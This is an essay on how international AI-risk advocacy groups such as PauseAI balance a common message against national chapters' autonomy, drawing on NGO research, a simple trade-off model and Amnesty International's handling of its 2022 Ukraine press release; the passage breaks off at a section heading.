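# Central message discipline and local autonomy in international AI risk advocacy

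## What do message discipline and local autonomy mean in an international movement?

An international movement is a set of groups in several countries that campaign for the same cause, usually under one name. Message discipline means keeping all the groups to the same public claims and demands. Local autonomy is a group's power to choose its own arguments, targets, allies, tactics or policy requests. The two conflict whenever a group sees a chance to win something at home that is outside the common message, or believes that its public would respond better to a different argument.

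Many such movements are federations, in which national or local units keep powers of their own and accept some common rules. NPC's *Federated charities*, a briefing for British charities, gives a narrower definition, in which one central and two or more local organisations operate under a single identity. The centre is the international office or board that acts for the whole organisation, and a chapter is a national or local unit. A centre often has less authority than the shared name implies. Ebrahim, Brown and Batliwala (2022), in *Governance for global integration*, studied ten international NGOs and found that headquarters struggled to coordinate advocacy across country units over which they had limited authority. One reason is that, as OpenGlobalRights' *Internationalization is about more than just advocacy* points out, an "international" NGO is usually a group of separate organisations,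 each with its own standing in national law, held together by trademark agreements.

### Why AI risk groups seek an international agreement

Groups that campaign on catastrophic AI risk mainly fear that a company will build superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. A modern AI system's behaviour comes from a training process that adjusts billions of numerical settings, rather than from code that developers write line by line. Nobody can reliably identify a goal in those settings or write one into them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capable enough system with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity, and could cause human extinction as a side effect. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38%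 of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans on all tasks.

Many of these groups want a pause, a halt to developing the most powerful AI systems until agreed safety conditions are met. A halt in one country may only move development elsewhere. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries alone might hold for a couple of years before the next developer caught up. They therefore drafted a treaty for all countries, led by the United States and China, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses that draft to study how inspectors could check a ban on research. Sceptics see the same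 problem as a reason not to pursue a halt. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and Anthropic noted that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability at issue. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, cites the episode as a reason to control the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop its development.

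A group's theory of change is its account of how actions such as leafleting and holding meetings are meant to lead to a goal such as a treaty. Clark, in *Theory of Change in a nutshell*, describes the method as working backwards from a long-term goal to the conditions that must come about first. PauseAI, an international citizens' movement, reasons in its *Theory of Change* that companies and countries are racing one another and that nobody should expect a local pause. It argues that a treaty needs politicians willing to open negotiations, which requires public awareness and support, so its members protest, lobby and inform the public. PauseAI also describes a second route through the supply chain for AI chips, where a halt by Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC or the machine-builder ASML would stop the whole industry. ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese, so chapters that agree on every step could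 still have different work to do at home.

### What "the message" covers

Arguments about message discipline often go wrong because people use "the message" for several things at once. Five are worth separating:

- The final goal is the outcome for which the movement campaigns, here an international treaty.
- The public demand is what the campaign asks a particular government or company to do.
- The factual claims are the statements about the world on which the case rests, forecasts included.
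- The frame is the way the campaign presents the problem, including which harm it puts first and whom it holds responsible.
- The tactics are what members actually do, such as marching, writing to legislators or going to court.

Campaigners treat a treaty as a fixed goal, though strictly it is a means of preventing a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues present their proposed treaty as an "end goal" for AI governance. Campaigners vary their other demands more easily. In October 2024 PauseAI (2024) sought a treaty that every UN member state would sign, and meanwhile urged individual countries to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, "right now". It singled out the United States, and California in particular. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, asks for a treaty and also for federal and state safeguards on frontier AI.

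Unlike demands, factual claims can turn out to be wrong. PauseAI's *Core Positions* lists ten claims that every chapter must adopt, including that AI will likely match or exceed human abilities within a decade and that alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems consistent with human values, will very likely remain unsolved over that period. How spokespeople introduce these claims depends on the audience. PauseAI's *Core Messaging and Talking Points* advises them to open with what listeners already see, such as AI replacing customer service jobs, rather than with science fiction.

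In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, the sociologists Benford and Snow (2000) divide framing into three tasks: identifying a problem and who is to blame for it, proposing a remedy, and giving people a reason to act. Groups that share a cause can disagree about any of these. In the 1980s, peace groups agreed that nuclear weapons threatened everyone but fought bitterly over what was to blame. Some blamed the defence industry or capitalism, and others blamed runaway technology, moral decline or one of the superpowers. The American movement against the death penalty split over remedy and method. One wing campaigned for abolition while the other went to court to save individual clients, and each recognised that it needed the other.

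A movement can therefore be strict about one layer and relaxed about another. The charter of PauseAI (2026) asks for a common mission, common values and a common message, and promises "significant local autonomy" in the same sentence. Older charities draw similar lines. Home-Start UK, a federation of local charities, sets concrete standards on safeguarding and governance but lets its members adapt their services to local need. One of its leaders says in Civil Society's *How do federated models respond to the challenges facing charities* that the tension never goes away. The layers are not fully independent, however. Benford and Snow report some evidence that the way a group diagnoses a problem limits which remedies seem reasonable, so a chapter that changes only its frame may eventually change its demand too.

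### The case for uniformity

A single demand is easier to recognise, and experimental evidence suggests that politicians respond to it. In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) showed Belgian national and regional politicians television news items about a demonstration over asylum procedures. The researchers varied how respectable, united, numerous and committed the demonstrators appeared. According to Pacific Standard's *Political Protests Can Indeed Work*, every banner in the united version carried the same message, while marchers in the other version aired various grievances. The crowd was either about 500 or more than 5,000. Afterwards the politicians said how important they found the issue, where they stood on it and what they meant to do. The demonstrators' numbers and unity influenced these answers most.

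That is good evidence about one march in one country, but it measured intentions. It did not test whether a government minister notices or minds when a chapter abroad asks for something different from the local one. *How Tilly's WUNC Works*, which reports three online experiments with bystanders, found that people were more willing to join a movement that combined a focus on a single issue with a demographically mixed membership.

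Credibility is another reason for message discipline. Benford and Snow argue that a frame persuades less when a movement's claims contradict each other or its conduct contradicts its claims. Their example is Operation Rescue, an American anti-abortion group that professed nonviolence but used tactics that broke with the nonviolent tradition, which limited its wider support. They concede that researchers had done little work on consistency. Still, the danger to an international movement is plausible, since a journalist or lobbyist can compare two chapters' statements in a few minutes.

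Every chapter also shares the movement's name and reputation. Kylander and Stone (2012), in *The Role of Brand in the Nonprofit Sector*, list Amnesty International among the world's most widely recognised brands and report that the public trusts such nonprofit brands more than the best-known commercial ones. A new chapter benefits from that trust immediately and can damage it for every other chapter. This is spillover, the effect of one unit's conduct on the reputation or prospects of the others. Many centres guard against such damage with a brand licence, a revocable permission to use the name and symbols.

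The last argument applies especially to campaigns for a treaty. If each government hesitates because it expects the others to carry on developing AI, pressure on one government achieves little by itself. When chapters make the same request to several governments in the same month, each government has some reason to think the others are hearing it too. Chapters that ask for a treaty in one country, a liability law in another and a copyright rule in a third may all be useful, but they don't give any government that reassurance.

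### The case for autonomy

People judge a message against their own lives and their country's past, which a distant office may know little about. Benford and Snow describe how feminism was received in the Czech Republic in the 1990s. The communist state had pushed women into paid work without relieving them of the work at home, so many women heard talk of equality as a return to something they had endured. A Czech chapter could have predicted this reaction, but a central office with a tested and successful feminist message would have had no reason to expect it. For the same reason, a chapter campaigning on AI might talk about jobs before extinction. *AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization* finds support for this approach in message tests.

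National law can make a common position risky for the people who must voice it. OpenGlobalRights reports that Amnesty members in Senegal were uncomfortable with making LGBT rights a priority because homosexuality was punishable by law there. The same global policy can therefore carry very different risks for members in Dakar and Paris.

Legitimacy matters as well, because legislators can dismiss a chapter that only reads out a foreign office's text. ActionAid, an international anti-poverty federation, gave its national members more power, and says in OpenGlobalRights' *Decentralizing can make global human rights groups stronger* that this strengthened its collective voice. ActionAid is defending its own reform, but it also openly describes the anxiety among affiliates in rich countries when they realised how much control they had lost, and worries about accountability to donors.

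A chapter that must send its proposed wording abroad for approval can also miss a regulatory opening, which is a realistic chance to change law or official policy in a given country. Such an opening may last only as long as a committee takes evidence.

Finally, chapters rely largely on volunteers, who cannot be ordered to continue. Most of PauseAI's national groups are volunteer-run and handle their own lobbying and media work. One volunteer, a maths teacher who became a founding director of PauseAI Australia, began approaching politicians in early 2025 without any connections and came to believe that direct personal contact works, according to a comment on *Existential AI Safety needs an effective social movement*. Nina Hall, a scholar of international relations, contrasts organisations that mobilise large memberships for quick actions with those that train members to lead their own campaigns,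 and notes that mobilising alone tends to produce shallow engagement. Members trained to lead may leave if they are then required to follow a script.

### Two chapters and one treaty

Suppose that two chapters of one federation both want a treaty against superintelligence. The jobs chapter is in a country whose parliament is debating job losses from automation. The audit chapter is in a country whose legislature is considering a bill to require independent safety audits of AI companies' systems. Each chapter would like to keep the final goal but change all four of the other layers.

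The demand is the first part of the message that chapters want to change. The audit chapter wants to say "pass the audit bill", because legislators can vote on that this year, whereas there is no treaty to vote on. But an audit regime rests on the assumption that companies will keep building and that inspectors can tell a safe system from a dangerous one. An opponent of the jobs chapter can then ask why the movement wants a worldwide halt if one of its own chapters thinks audits are enough. The jobs chapter wants a rule that employers must consult staff before automating their work. That request may put off business-minded legislators in the audit chapter's country, who had thought the movement was concerned with technical safety.

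Both chapters can limit this damage by presenting the national measure as a step towards the treaty. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their own agreement in stages, so the idea is already familiar to advocates of a halt. This approach works only if the chapter keeps mentioning the treaty after the bill has passed.

The effects of changing factual claims are harder to contain within one country. The jobs chapter will be tempted to forecast how many jobs AI will destroy and by when. If those losses don't happen by that date, the movement's forecasts about superintelligence will look less credible everywhere. The audit chapter may soften the claim that alignment will very likely stay unsolved for a decade, because it makes an auditor's certificate sound worthless. Chapters abroad that still make the claim at full strength will then appear to be exaggerating.

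One chapter frames the problem as lost livelihoods and blames employers and AI companies, while the other frames it as untested systems and blames unaccountable developers. If the harm is unemployment, retraining and benefits seem a more natural response than a treaty on superintelligence. But the two issues can be linked, since Scher and colleagues expect a halt to help against mass unemployment too and say that people may support one without worrying about misaligned AI. Benford and Snow cite a hypothesis from research on West German campaigns that a frame covering more problems can reach more groups, provided that people can see how the problems connect. The jobs chapter has to explain that connection each time. Otherwise, the audit chapter will be left with allies who lose interest when it starts discussing extinction.

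Tactics probably get the least attention abroad. The jobs chapter marches with trade unions and the audit chapter briefs committee staff in private, and in most weeks neither will hear much about the other. The exception is conduct striking enough to make foreign news. If the jobs chapter held a violent march, it would come up in every meeting the audit chapter had, and if the audit chapter appeared in a friendly photograph with an AI executive, the unions could stop working with the jobs chapter.

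Amnesty International, Greenpeace and the climate networks are useful comparisons because they have pressed common aims on governments with different laws and publics for decades, or for several years in the case of the newer climate groups. They also divided power in different ways, from binding common policy to chapters that anyone could start, so their histories can be used to compare arrangements that AI risk groups have only begun to try.

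## Which decisions does research on international NGOs say to centralise?

Arguments about how far to centralise a movement often involve several powers at once. In *Internal Affairs* (2012), the political scientist Wendy Wong argues that international NGOs influence governments most when they centralise some of these powers and spread the others among their members. Her subject is agenda-setting, which usually means choosing an organisation's issues and demands, but she uses the term to include acting on them too.

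In *Internal, Interactive, and Institutional Factors*, the policy scholars Heiss and Johnson review her book and define the three powers she distinguishes. Proposal power is the ability to put an idea forward for the rest of the organisation to consider, as when a member of the audit chapter suggests that the whole movement should back audit laws. Enforcement power is the ability to veto plans and force compliance, as when an international board forbids the chapter to endorse its local bill. Implementation power is the ability to carry out the agenda, as when volunteers brief committee staff.

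Wong concluded that NGOs gain most traction in international politics when they centralise proposal and enforcement but decentralise implementation. Conventional wisdom had attributed NGOs' success to having the right cause or the most resources. She drew on four organisations that work mainly on human rights (Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, Anti-Slavery International and the International League of Human Rights) and three that are better known for aid (Oxfam International, Médecins sans Frontières and the International Committee of the Red Cross).

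She argues that the agenda loses focus if many units can propose issues and enforce their choices. But if the centre also does all the campaigning, she expects the organisation to have a smaller, less active network that adapts badly to new opportunities.

Wong later restated the argument for campaigners in openDemocracy's *A time for change?*. She wrote that a small number of people should decide what an NGO pursues, and that the whole organisation and its supporters should then promote that agenda in their own ways. Two of her examples are treaty campaigns. The coalition against landmines was open to many groups, but its leading NGOs set a clear agenda. Advocates of an Arms Trade Treaty lacked a cohesive agenda for years, until a coalition called Control Arms gave them common focal points and tactics. Wong mentions these cases only briefly and doesn't consider what else changed in the same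 years, but they suggest that separate organisations can follow a central agenda.

Enforcement is probably the hardest of the three powers for a centre to obtain, since chapters are often legally independent. In the ten advocacy NGOs they studied, Ebrahim and colleagues found four structures, which they call federation, confederation, network and constituency backbone. Headquarters used both formal and informal authority to bring their units together. A centre can therefore have some of the influence that Wong recommends without a written right of veto, although informal authority may fail in a serious dispute.

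### How strong is the evidence?

Seven organisations are too few to separate the effect of structure from that of money, age or staff. The book also covers Amnesty at much greater length than the other organisations. Heiss and Johnson point out that Amnesty's success prompted the research and its experience shaped the theory, which Wong then tested mostly on Amnesty. They add that an NGO could distribute the three powers perfectly and still fail because of its staff, its relations with donors and governments, or the laws it works under.

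Success is also hard to measure. Wong focuses largely on political salience, meaning how prominent an issue becomes for governments and other outsiders. She proposes to measure it by counting the economic sanctions that states impose over a human rights issue. Her data cover nearly a century, and basic human rights were the main motive for almost half of all sanctions since the 1980s. However, as Heiss and Johnson object, she uses this measure in her first chapter and never connects particular sanctions to the NGOs in her case studies. The measure also misses issues that politicians take seriously but on which commercial or ideological interests block sanctions.

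Salience is also only one of a campaign's goals. AI risk groups could persuade every parliament to debate superintelligence, and so score highly on salience, without persuading any government to negotiate a treaty.

Success might also cause centralisation. An NGO that governments already listen to has a valuable reputation to protect and can afford a large central staff, and its national units have more to lose by leaving. The histories of Oxfam and Save the Children make this plausible, since both were well known long before they formed international bodies. According to Wong's article for openDemocracy, Oxfam International dates only from 1994, and Save the Children formed its international body in 2009 after decades of effort. A better test would follow many NGOs, including obscure ones, from before they changed their structure.

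*International NGO Centralization and Leader-Perceived Effectiveness* (Tran, 2019) examined a larger sample, of 152 NGOs based in the United States, to see how centralisation relates to effectiveness as perceived by each organisation's leader. These ratings cannot settle whether Wong is right, because perceived effectiveness is not the same as influence on governments and leaders may favour a structure that gives them control.

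### What national offices campaign on

Outsiders can't easily see who holds power in an NGO. In a 2017 study, Luxon and Wong looked for signs of it in the campaigns that NGOs advertise. They compared Amnesty with Greenpeace, using case studies and a new dataset drawn from their websites. Both NGOs recruit members of the public in many countries, but Amnesty works on human rights and Greenpeace on the environment. Earlier scholars had suggested that mediating between global and local concerns was a feature of environmental advocacy in particular, so finding the same pattern at Amnesty would count against that explanation.

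Luxon and Wong gathered their data in the summer of 2013. They covered all the national sites in English or French, the two dominant languages in both organisations, which gave them a wide range of richer and poorer countries. They compared each site's campaigns with those of the international office, counting matching campaigns as shared and the rest as independent. They also recorded which international campaigns each national office had taken up, counting each international campaign once even if several of the office's campaigns matched it.

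Applying the coding rule strictly, the researchers counted "Torture" as an independent campaign because several Amnesty national sites listed it and the international site did not at the time. They acknowledged that opposing torture was hardly a departure for Amnesty. They also found that other national offices were running some of the campaigns coded as independent: two in Togo, two in Senegal and one in Ireland. For both reasons, the coding overstates how independently national offices acted.

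The website data can also exaggerate agreement between offices. Two offices may both advertise a climate campaign while one asks for a carbon tax and the other for an end to coal. The data are much better evidence of which issues offices choose than of their demands, frames or tactics.

Luxon and Wong found a balance between global unity and local diversity in both organisations. They interpret it as centralised agenda-setting combined with decentralised implementation, the arrangement Wong had recommended. The study shows that this arrangement exists outside human rights work and is visible in what the offices publish. It does not show that the arrangement makes campaigns more successful, since both NGOs were prominent and the data come from a single summer. Researchers also cannot tell from a website whether an international campaign began as a national office's proposal. Luxon and Wong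 describe a "measurement gap" that affects what researchers can conclude about NGOs' accountability and effectiveness.

### Why NGOs centralise, and what stays national

NGOs have reasons to centralise besides influence over governments. Luxon and Wong expect any international NGO to face pressure both to maintain a global brand and to mobilise very different publics. They also stress that leaders often choose a structure deliberately at a particular moment. For instance, the decision to form Greenpeace International in 1979 was controversial, and Amnesty had intense internal debates over who could do research.

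*Come Together?*, a 2013 article by Wong and fellow political scientist Sarah Stroup, examines why NGOs centralise and describes different pathways to centralisation. Heiss and Johnson think this joint work improves on Wong's book because it connects an NGO's internal structure with its outside relationships and the laws and customs around it. On this view, a structure that suits one NGO may be hard for another to adopt, even if both accept Wong's argument.

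Stroup's book *Borders Among Activists* (2012) examines how those laws and customs shape NGOs from the United States, Britain and France. She groups the national influences into regulation, access to decision-makers, funding, and ties to other organisations. Heiss and Johnson summarise her comparison of two aid charities during the occupation of Iraq. CARE USA received American government grants and stayed relatively quiet about the war, while Oxfam depended more on private donations and publicly opposed it. In France, where the state gives volunteers legal protection and sometimes compensation, NGOs rely heavily on them and are highly decentralised.

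These pressures also produce differences between branches of the same NGO, even in Amnesty, one of the more centralised human rights organisations. *Global Human Rights Organizations and National Patterns* (Savelsberg, 2018) reports Stroup's finding that Amnesty's American section depended more than others on large gifts from less involved supporters. An American staff member told Stroup that colleagues in the United States thought about "timeliness and impact", while the London secretariat was unhurried and more thorough.

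Savelsberg examined how far such differences affect the message. He interviewed ten Amnesty staff and volunteers, in London and in several national sections, about the mass violence in Darfur, in western Sudan. All of them wanted those responsible brought to justice, and nearly all saw the violence as a crime by the Sudanese state. They relied first on Amnesty's own research. A French staff member said he generally waited for London's strategy and then organised meetings with officials, public events and press work in France.

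The sections nevertheless approached the subject differently. The French section concentrated on former French colonies, where it expected its government to have influence. Amnesty's small Austrian section had an opportunity that no central plan could have anticipated. It took up Darfur after a journalist found a rebel there with a new Austrian-made Glock pistol, despite an arms embargo. Glock sued Amnesty and the head of the section, and lost after three years of litigation that brought the issue wide publicity.

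Germany was a harder case because many members there came from the peace movement. In 2006 they objected when Amnesty discussed a stronger mandate for the United Nations, because they associated intervention with military force. They disagreed about the remedy, which is more serious than a difference in emphasis. Savelsberg concludes that local adaptation did not weaken the unified message in official outlets such as the American section's website. His sample is small, and he cannot tell whether members agreed because they had learned Amnesty's outlook or because people with that outlook joined. Still, the interviews show that sections kept a common account of a problem while using very different local opportunities for advocacy.

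### A model of the trade-off

A small calculation can show what a movement gains and loses by allowing such variation. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that a message can lie anywhere on a scale from 0, where it concerns only lost jobs, to 10, where it concerns only human extinction. Chapter i has a locally best message tᵢ and actually uses the message aᵢ. The movement's total loss is the sum, over all chapters, of

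(aᵢ − tᵢ)² + k(aᵢ − m)²

where m is the average of the messages in use. The first term is the cost of using a message that fits the local public badly. The second is the cost of differing from the other chapters, and k sets how much inconsistency matters. Squaring makes one large mismatch worse than several small ones.

Suppose two chapters' best messages are 0 and 10. If both must use 5, each is 5 points from its best message and the loss is 25 + 25 = 50, whatever the value of k. If each uses its own best message, there is no local mismatch, but each is 5 points from the average and the loss is 50k. The best compromise lies between these. If the chapters use messages at distance d on either side of 5, the loss is 2(5 − d)² + 2kd². The minimum is 50k/(1 + k), at d = 5/(1 + k).

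| k | Messages in the best compromise | Loss with the compromise | Loss with full autonomy | Loss with a uniform message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 and 9 | 10 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 2.5 and 7.5 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 4 and 6 | 40 | 200 | 50 |

A uniform message is better than full autonomy only when k is above 1. The compromise is better than both at every positive value of k. When k is 0.25, it reduces the loss by only 2.5 compared with full autonomy. When k is 4, it reduces the loss by 10 compared with a uniform message, and a movement might reasonably give that up for a rule that everyone can remember. The reduction is largest when k is 1, where the compromise halves the loss from either extreme.

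The value of k need not be the same for everything a chapter says and does. Two chapters that ask for incompatible treaties probably do each other more harm than two that hold different kinds of meeting, so k should be higher for the final goal than for most tactics. However, nobody has measured k for a real movement. The model also assumes that a message halfway between the messages suited to two places works moderately well in both, but a campaign that gives equal time to jobs and extinction may confuse both publics.

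### When chapters know more than the centre

The most important omission is that the centre may not know each chapter's tᵢ. It has to ask, and a chapter that wants more freedom has a reason to exaggerate how unusual its country is. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) analysed this problem for a company with two divisions. Its loss has the same form as the one above, with k equal to four times the paper's measure of the importance of coordination. Each manager knows only their own division's conditions and cares more about its results than about the other's. Headquarters cares equally about both but has to rely on what the managers tell it.

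A chapter that cares only about its own loss has an incentive to exaggerate how far its best message is from the middle of the scale, because it knows that the centre will pull its message towards the middle. Under the formulas of Alonso and colleagues, a chapter whose best message is 5 points from the middle would like the centre to believe that the distance is about 5.3 points when k is 0.25, 6 points when k is 1 and 7.5 points when k is 4, so the incentive grows with the need for consistency. The centre expects this and discounts precise claims. As a result, chapters can credibly report only that their best message lies within some range. The ranges are wider for the chapters furthest from the middle, which are also the chapters that lose the most from a common message.

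The alternative is to let the chapters talk to each other and then decide for themselves. They exaggerate here too, and the centre always learns at least as much from them as they learn from one another. But as coordination becomes more important, each chapter has more reason to listen to the other, so their communication improves while communication with the centre gets worse. Decentralisation does better, however important coordination becomes, if each chapter gives its own results less than 17/28 (about 61%) of the weight in its decisions and the other chapter's results the rest. It also does better whenever coordination matters little. The centre should decide when chapters are strongly biased towards their own results and coordination is important.

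Even then, the advantage can be modest. For chapters that care only about themselves, the same formulas imply that the expected loss under decentralisation is about 8% lower than under centralisation when k is 0.25, about 2% higher when k is 1, and about 9% higher when k is 4. These figures are averages over chapters whose best messages vary at random, so they are not comparable with the losses in the table.

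This qualifies Wong's advice, because giving the centre enforcement power can reduce the quality of the information it needs to use that power well. One response is to give chapters regular ways to coordinate directly with each other. Alonso and colleagues cite General Motors, whose president Alfred Sloan set up a technical committee in 1923 for engineers from different divisions to exchange ideas, without reducing the division managers' authority.

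A movement differs from this model in ways that could favour either central control or local autonomy. Its centre may not be neutral, because its staff know some countries better than others and its donors may prefer one frame. Its chapters also depend on volunteers, who can leave if they dislike a decision, which the model's divisions cannot do. On the other hand, in the model, headquarters cannot check what managers say. A movement's centre can test the same messages in several countries, and a chapter that claims its public is unlike any other would then have to explain the results.

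## How has Amnesty International kept one position across its national sections?

Amnesty International, on which Wong based much of her theory, keeps its national sections to one position mainly by giving them all the same research. Staff at Amnesty's central body, the International Secretariat, investigate abuses, decide what the evidence shows and publish the findings under Amnesty's name. The sections then campaign on those findings, so factual claims are the most centralised part of Amnesty's message. Sections have considerable freedom over tactics.

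Members influence policy and leadership through votes. Section delegates used to meet in an International Council, the movement's highest decision-making body, but a Global Assembly replaced it after reforms that began in 2013. According to Accountable Now's *Amnesty International Independent Review Panel Feedback* (2019), an assessment by a body that reviews NGOs' accountability reports, each national entity has one vote in the assembly. The assembly elects the International Board, to which the Secretary General reports. Equal votes give small sections far more formal weight than their resources would. Amnesty International's *Global Transition Programme Roadmap* (2013) put the share of income from Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand at 95%.

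Members have used International Council meetings to change what Amnesty works on. At the 1995 meeting, African delegates argued that Amnesty would become irrelevant in their societies if it ignored female genital mutilation. OpenGlobalRights' *New trend, old roots*, which gives an eyewitness account of that debate, credits members from the global South with helping to get Amnesty working on women's rights, HIV, and economic and social rights.

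Amnesty relies on a first review, a legal review and a final review to check a report's accuracy before publication, rather than on a vote by delegates. A section that disputes a finding has to persuade the people who approve the report, which is difficult unless the section sees the draft in time.

### The own-country rule

Amnesty's original rules also restricted members' work on abuses in their own country. A member in Madrid might write letters for a prisoner in Prague, but would leave Spanish prisoners to members elsewhere. OpenGlobalRights describes the rule as one way to reinforce solidarity, the idea that ordinary people have a stake in opposing abuses wherever they occur.

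The rule also supported Amnesty's claim to be impartial, since a government could less easily dismiss foreign letter-writers as its domestic opponents. *Moving Amnesty closer to the ground is necessary, not simple*, a defence of Amnesty's later reforms by its leadership on OpenGlobalRights, quotes the founder, Peter Benenson, as warning that campaigns "brought by one country, or party, against another" often only intensified persecution. The rule gave members some protection too, because the police had less reason to arrest someone for writing about a foreign prison than for investigating the local one. It probably also made message discipline easier, because sections that did not work on their own countries had few occasions to tell London that it had misunderstood the facts.

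The main drawback of requiring members to work on other countries was that it made recruitment harder. In 1989 the International Council made membership growth a top priority, and by the early 1990s Amnesty was spending nearly 10% of its international budget on expanding and supporting sections beyond Europe and North America. It gained about a dozen sections that decade, including in South Korea, Nepal and Benin, but had to close several others in which it had invested heavily. OpenGlobalRights calls work on other countries "a hard sell" to volunteers who wanted to deal with urgent problems at home. The rule was only part of the explanation, because small groups of volunteers also had to run a governing board, raise money and join internal policy debates, often in translation.

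Amnesty relaxed the rule as its leaders came to believe that people inside a country were the main force for change there. By 2011 they were planning new national offices in Brazil, India and Nigeria, and wanted more members in the fast-growing economies to influence those governments' domestic as well as foreign policies. Relaxing the rule made Amnesty more useful to local activists but also created a new source of conflict, because a section that works on its own government has independent knowledge of the facts, and its staff have to live with the reaction to whatever Amnesty publishes.

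### Moving Closer to the Ground

The plan for those offices was part of a larger reform called "Moving Closer to the Ground". In an August 2011 blueprint, Amnesty International (2011) proposed moving much of the Secretariat from London to regional hubs. The Secretary General, Salil Shetty, argued that political power was shifting towards countries where Amnesty was weak. The global North had 13% of the world's population but 87% of Amnesty's members and supporters. Shetty also wanted staff to be closer to where abuses happened so they could respond faster and gather stronger evidence.

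Each hub would combine research, campaigning and media work under one director, while London would remain responsible for consistency. Under the blueprint, research programme directors would stay in charge of the quality of findings in each continent, and senior directors would be responsible for keeping the whole organisation coherent.

Sections broadly supported the idea but worried about control of research. Amnesty Sweden, in its reply to the blueprint (*Svenska sektionens svar på Blueprint for Moving Closer to the Ground*), welcomed the prospect of greater local relevance. But it objected to dividing responsibility for the hubs among several senior directors and wanted one of them to answer for all research. It also feared that Amnesty might become a "constellation" of regional human rights organisations, each focused on its own part of the world. The section was asking for more central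 control over facts, presumably because every section has to defend Amnesty's research to its own public.

The leadership changed the plan in response to such comments. Under the 2013 roadmap, all hub directors would report to a single senior director for operations. This only partly met the Swedish request, because that director was not responsible for research. Amnesty also postponed the moves in the Middle East and North Africa because of the upheaval there, and in Europe because of what it called "internal complexities". The consultancy Accenture had meanwhile found serious gaps in the organisation's readiness for change, and in April 2012 senior managers drew up a five-point plan to close them.

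Many staff thought the plan was still badly prepared. A Guardian report from late 2012, reprinted in the Taipei Times, described strikes at both the Secretariat and the British section, and a vote of no confidence in management. The British section called an extraordinary general meeting because more than 100 members had expressed concern. It planned to cut 23 of its 171 posts, while the Secretariat intended to open ten hubs and move some of its 500 London staff abroad. Strikers complained about worse redundancy terms, the security of offices in dangerous places and possible damage to Amnesty's impartiality. One worker feared that the hubs would do more for publicity than for human rights. Most of the staff interviewed nevertheless agreed with the move in principle. Kate Allen, who led the British section, defended it by arguing that nobody could lobby a government effectively "just by flying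 in".

Amnesty went ahead with the moves, sending most of the Africa programme to Dakar, Nairobi and Johannesburg and work on East Asia to Hong Kong. It declared the relocation programme complete in 2017. Accountable Now's reviewers welcomed closer ties with local communities but were concerned that the new arrangements had increased stress among staff. Their assessment relied largely on Amnesty's own account of its progress.

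It is less clear that decision-making moved with the offices. According to OpenGlobalRights, the leadership said London would still provide "overall strategy, coherence and quality assurance" after the reform. The roadmap had also introduced reporting to two managers, for example a hub director and a team in London. A researcher in Dakar might therefore have gained influence over which abuses Amnesty investigated but no authority to approve the result. The clearest test came five years after the programme ended, when a team at the Secretariat wanted to publish something that Amnesty's office in the country concerned thought harmful.

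### The Ukraine press release

Amnesty published more than two dozen items on Russian violations in Ukraine between February and July 2022. While investigating Russian war crimes, researchers from its Crisis Response Programme, a Secretariat team that specialises in wars and emergencies, repeatedly came across Ukrainian troops in hospitals, schools and residential areas. The researchers drafted a press release accusing Ukrainian forces of endangering civilians. Amnesty's board later appointed independent reviewers and published a summary of their findings, the *Ukraine Organizational Report*, which makes it possible to reconstruct what happened.

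| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 July | The crisis team and the regional office for Europe and Central Asia discuss the proposed release |
| 12 July | The Secretary General congratulates the researchers by email |
| 14 July | The director of Amnesty Ukraine asks for the government to have a right of reply |
| 15 July | Staff agree to write to the defence minister |
| 22 July | Amnesty Ukraine sees the text for the first time, when it is almost final |
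| 27 July | Amnesty emails the letter, leaving five working days for an answer |
| 2 August | National sections receive the release under embargo |
| 4 August | Amnesty publishes it just after midnight |

Amnesty Ukraine was legally a representative office of the Secretariat rather than a section. Its staff worked for the Secretariat, and its director reported to the regional director. They had no part in the decision to publish. Some colleagues thought leaving them out would protect them, because they could truthfully deny having produced the release. Others apparently doubted whether people whose country was under attack could be impartial about its army. Much the same reasons had once supported the own-country rule, and here they kept the people who knew Ukraine best out of the discussion.

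The office's director, Oksana Pokalchuk, pressed for dialogue with the Ukrainian government to protect civilians and reduce the risks of publication. Several people involved in the discussions argued that a release about Ukrainian conduct alone would cause a backlash without making civilians safer. Supporters of publication replied that Amnesty had not negotiated with Russia before criticising it, so private talks with Ukraine would not be impartial. The Secretary General's email of 12 July led the Ukrainian staff to think the main decisions were final, and they then concentrated on limiting the damage. Amnesty agreed to hire a Ukrainian public relations agency and not to translate the release into Russian, though automatic translation on social media probably made withholding a Russian version useless.

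In response, President Volodymyr Zelensky criticised Amnesty, and Amnesty Ukraine lost partners. Secretary General Agnès Callamard made matters worse with a tweet that seemed to blame "social media mobs and trolls". Pokalchuk published a critical statement on Facebook and announced her resignation there the next day.

The release also hurt sections far from Ukraine. Some faced pickets and death threats, and a few lost so much income that they needed help from a solidarity fund. The Secretariat at first advised sections not to give interviews, which was impractical for those whose members, partners and local media were demanding answers. In other countries the release attracted little notice or was even welcomed, so a single instruction suited few sections well.

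Two sections in countries with large Ukrainian communities openly criticised the Secretariat. Amnesty International USA expressed deep concern about the resignation and possible risks to staff, and acknowledged complaints about the release's framing, timing and legal analysis. Amnesty International Canada's English-speaking section went further in its *Response to Amnesty International’s August 4, 2022, Press Release*. It regretted the lack of context and legal analysis, and accused the Secretariat of returning to "outdated ways of working" that centralised knowledge and decisions despite the earlier reform. Both sections continued to condemn Russian attacks, and neither disputed that Ukrainian troops had been in civilian areas.

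#### What the organisational review found

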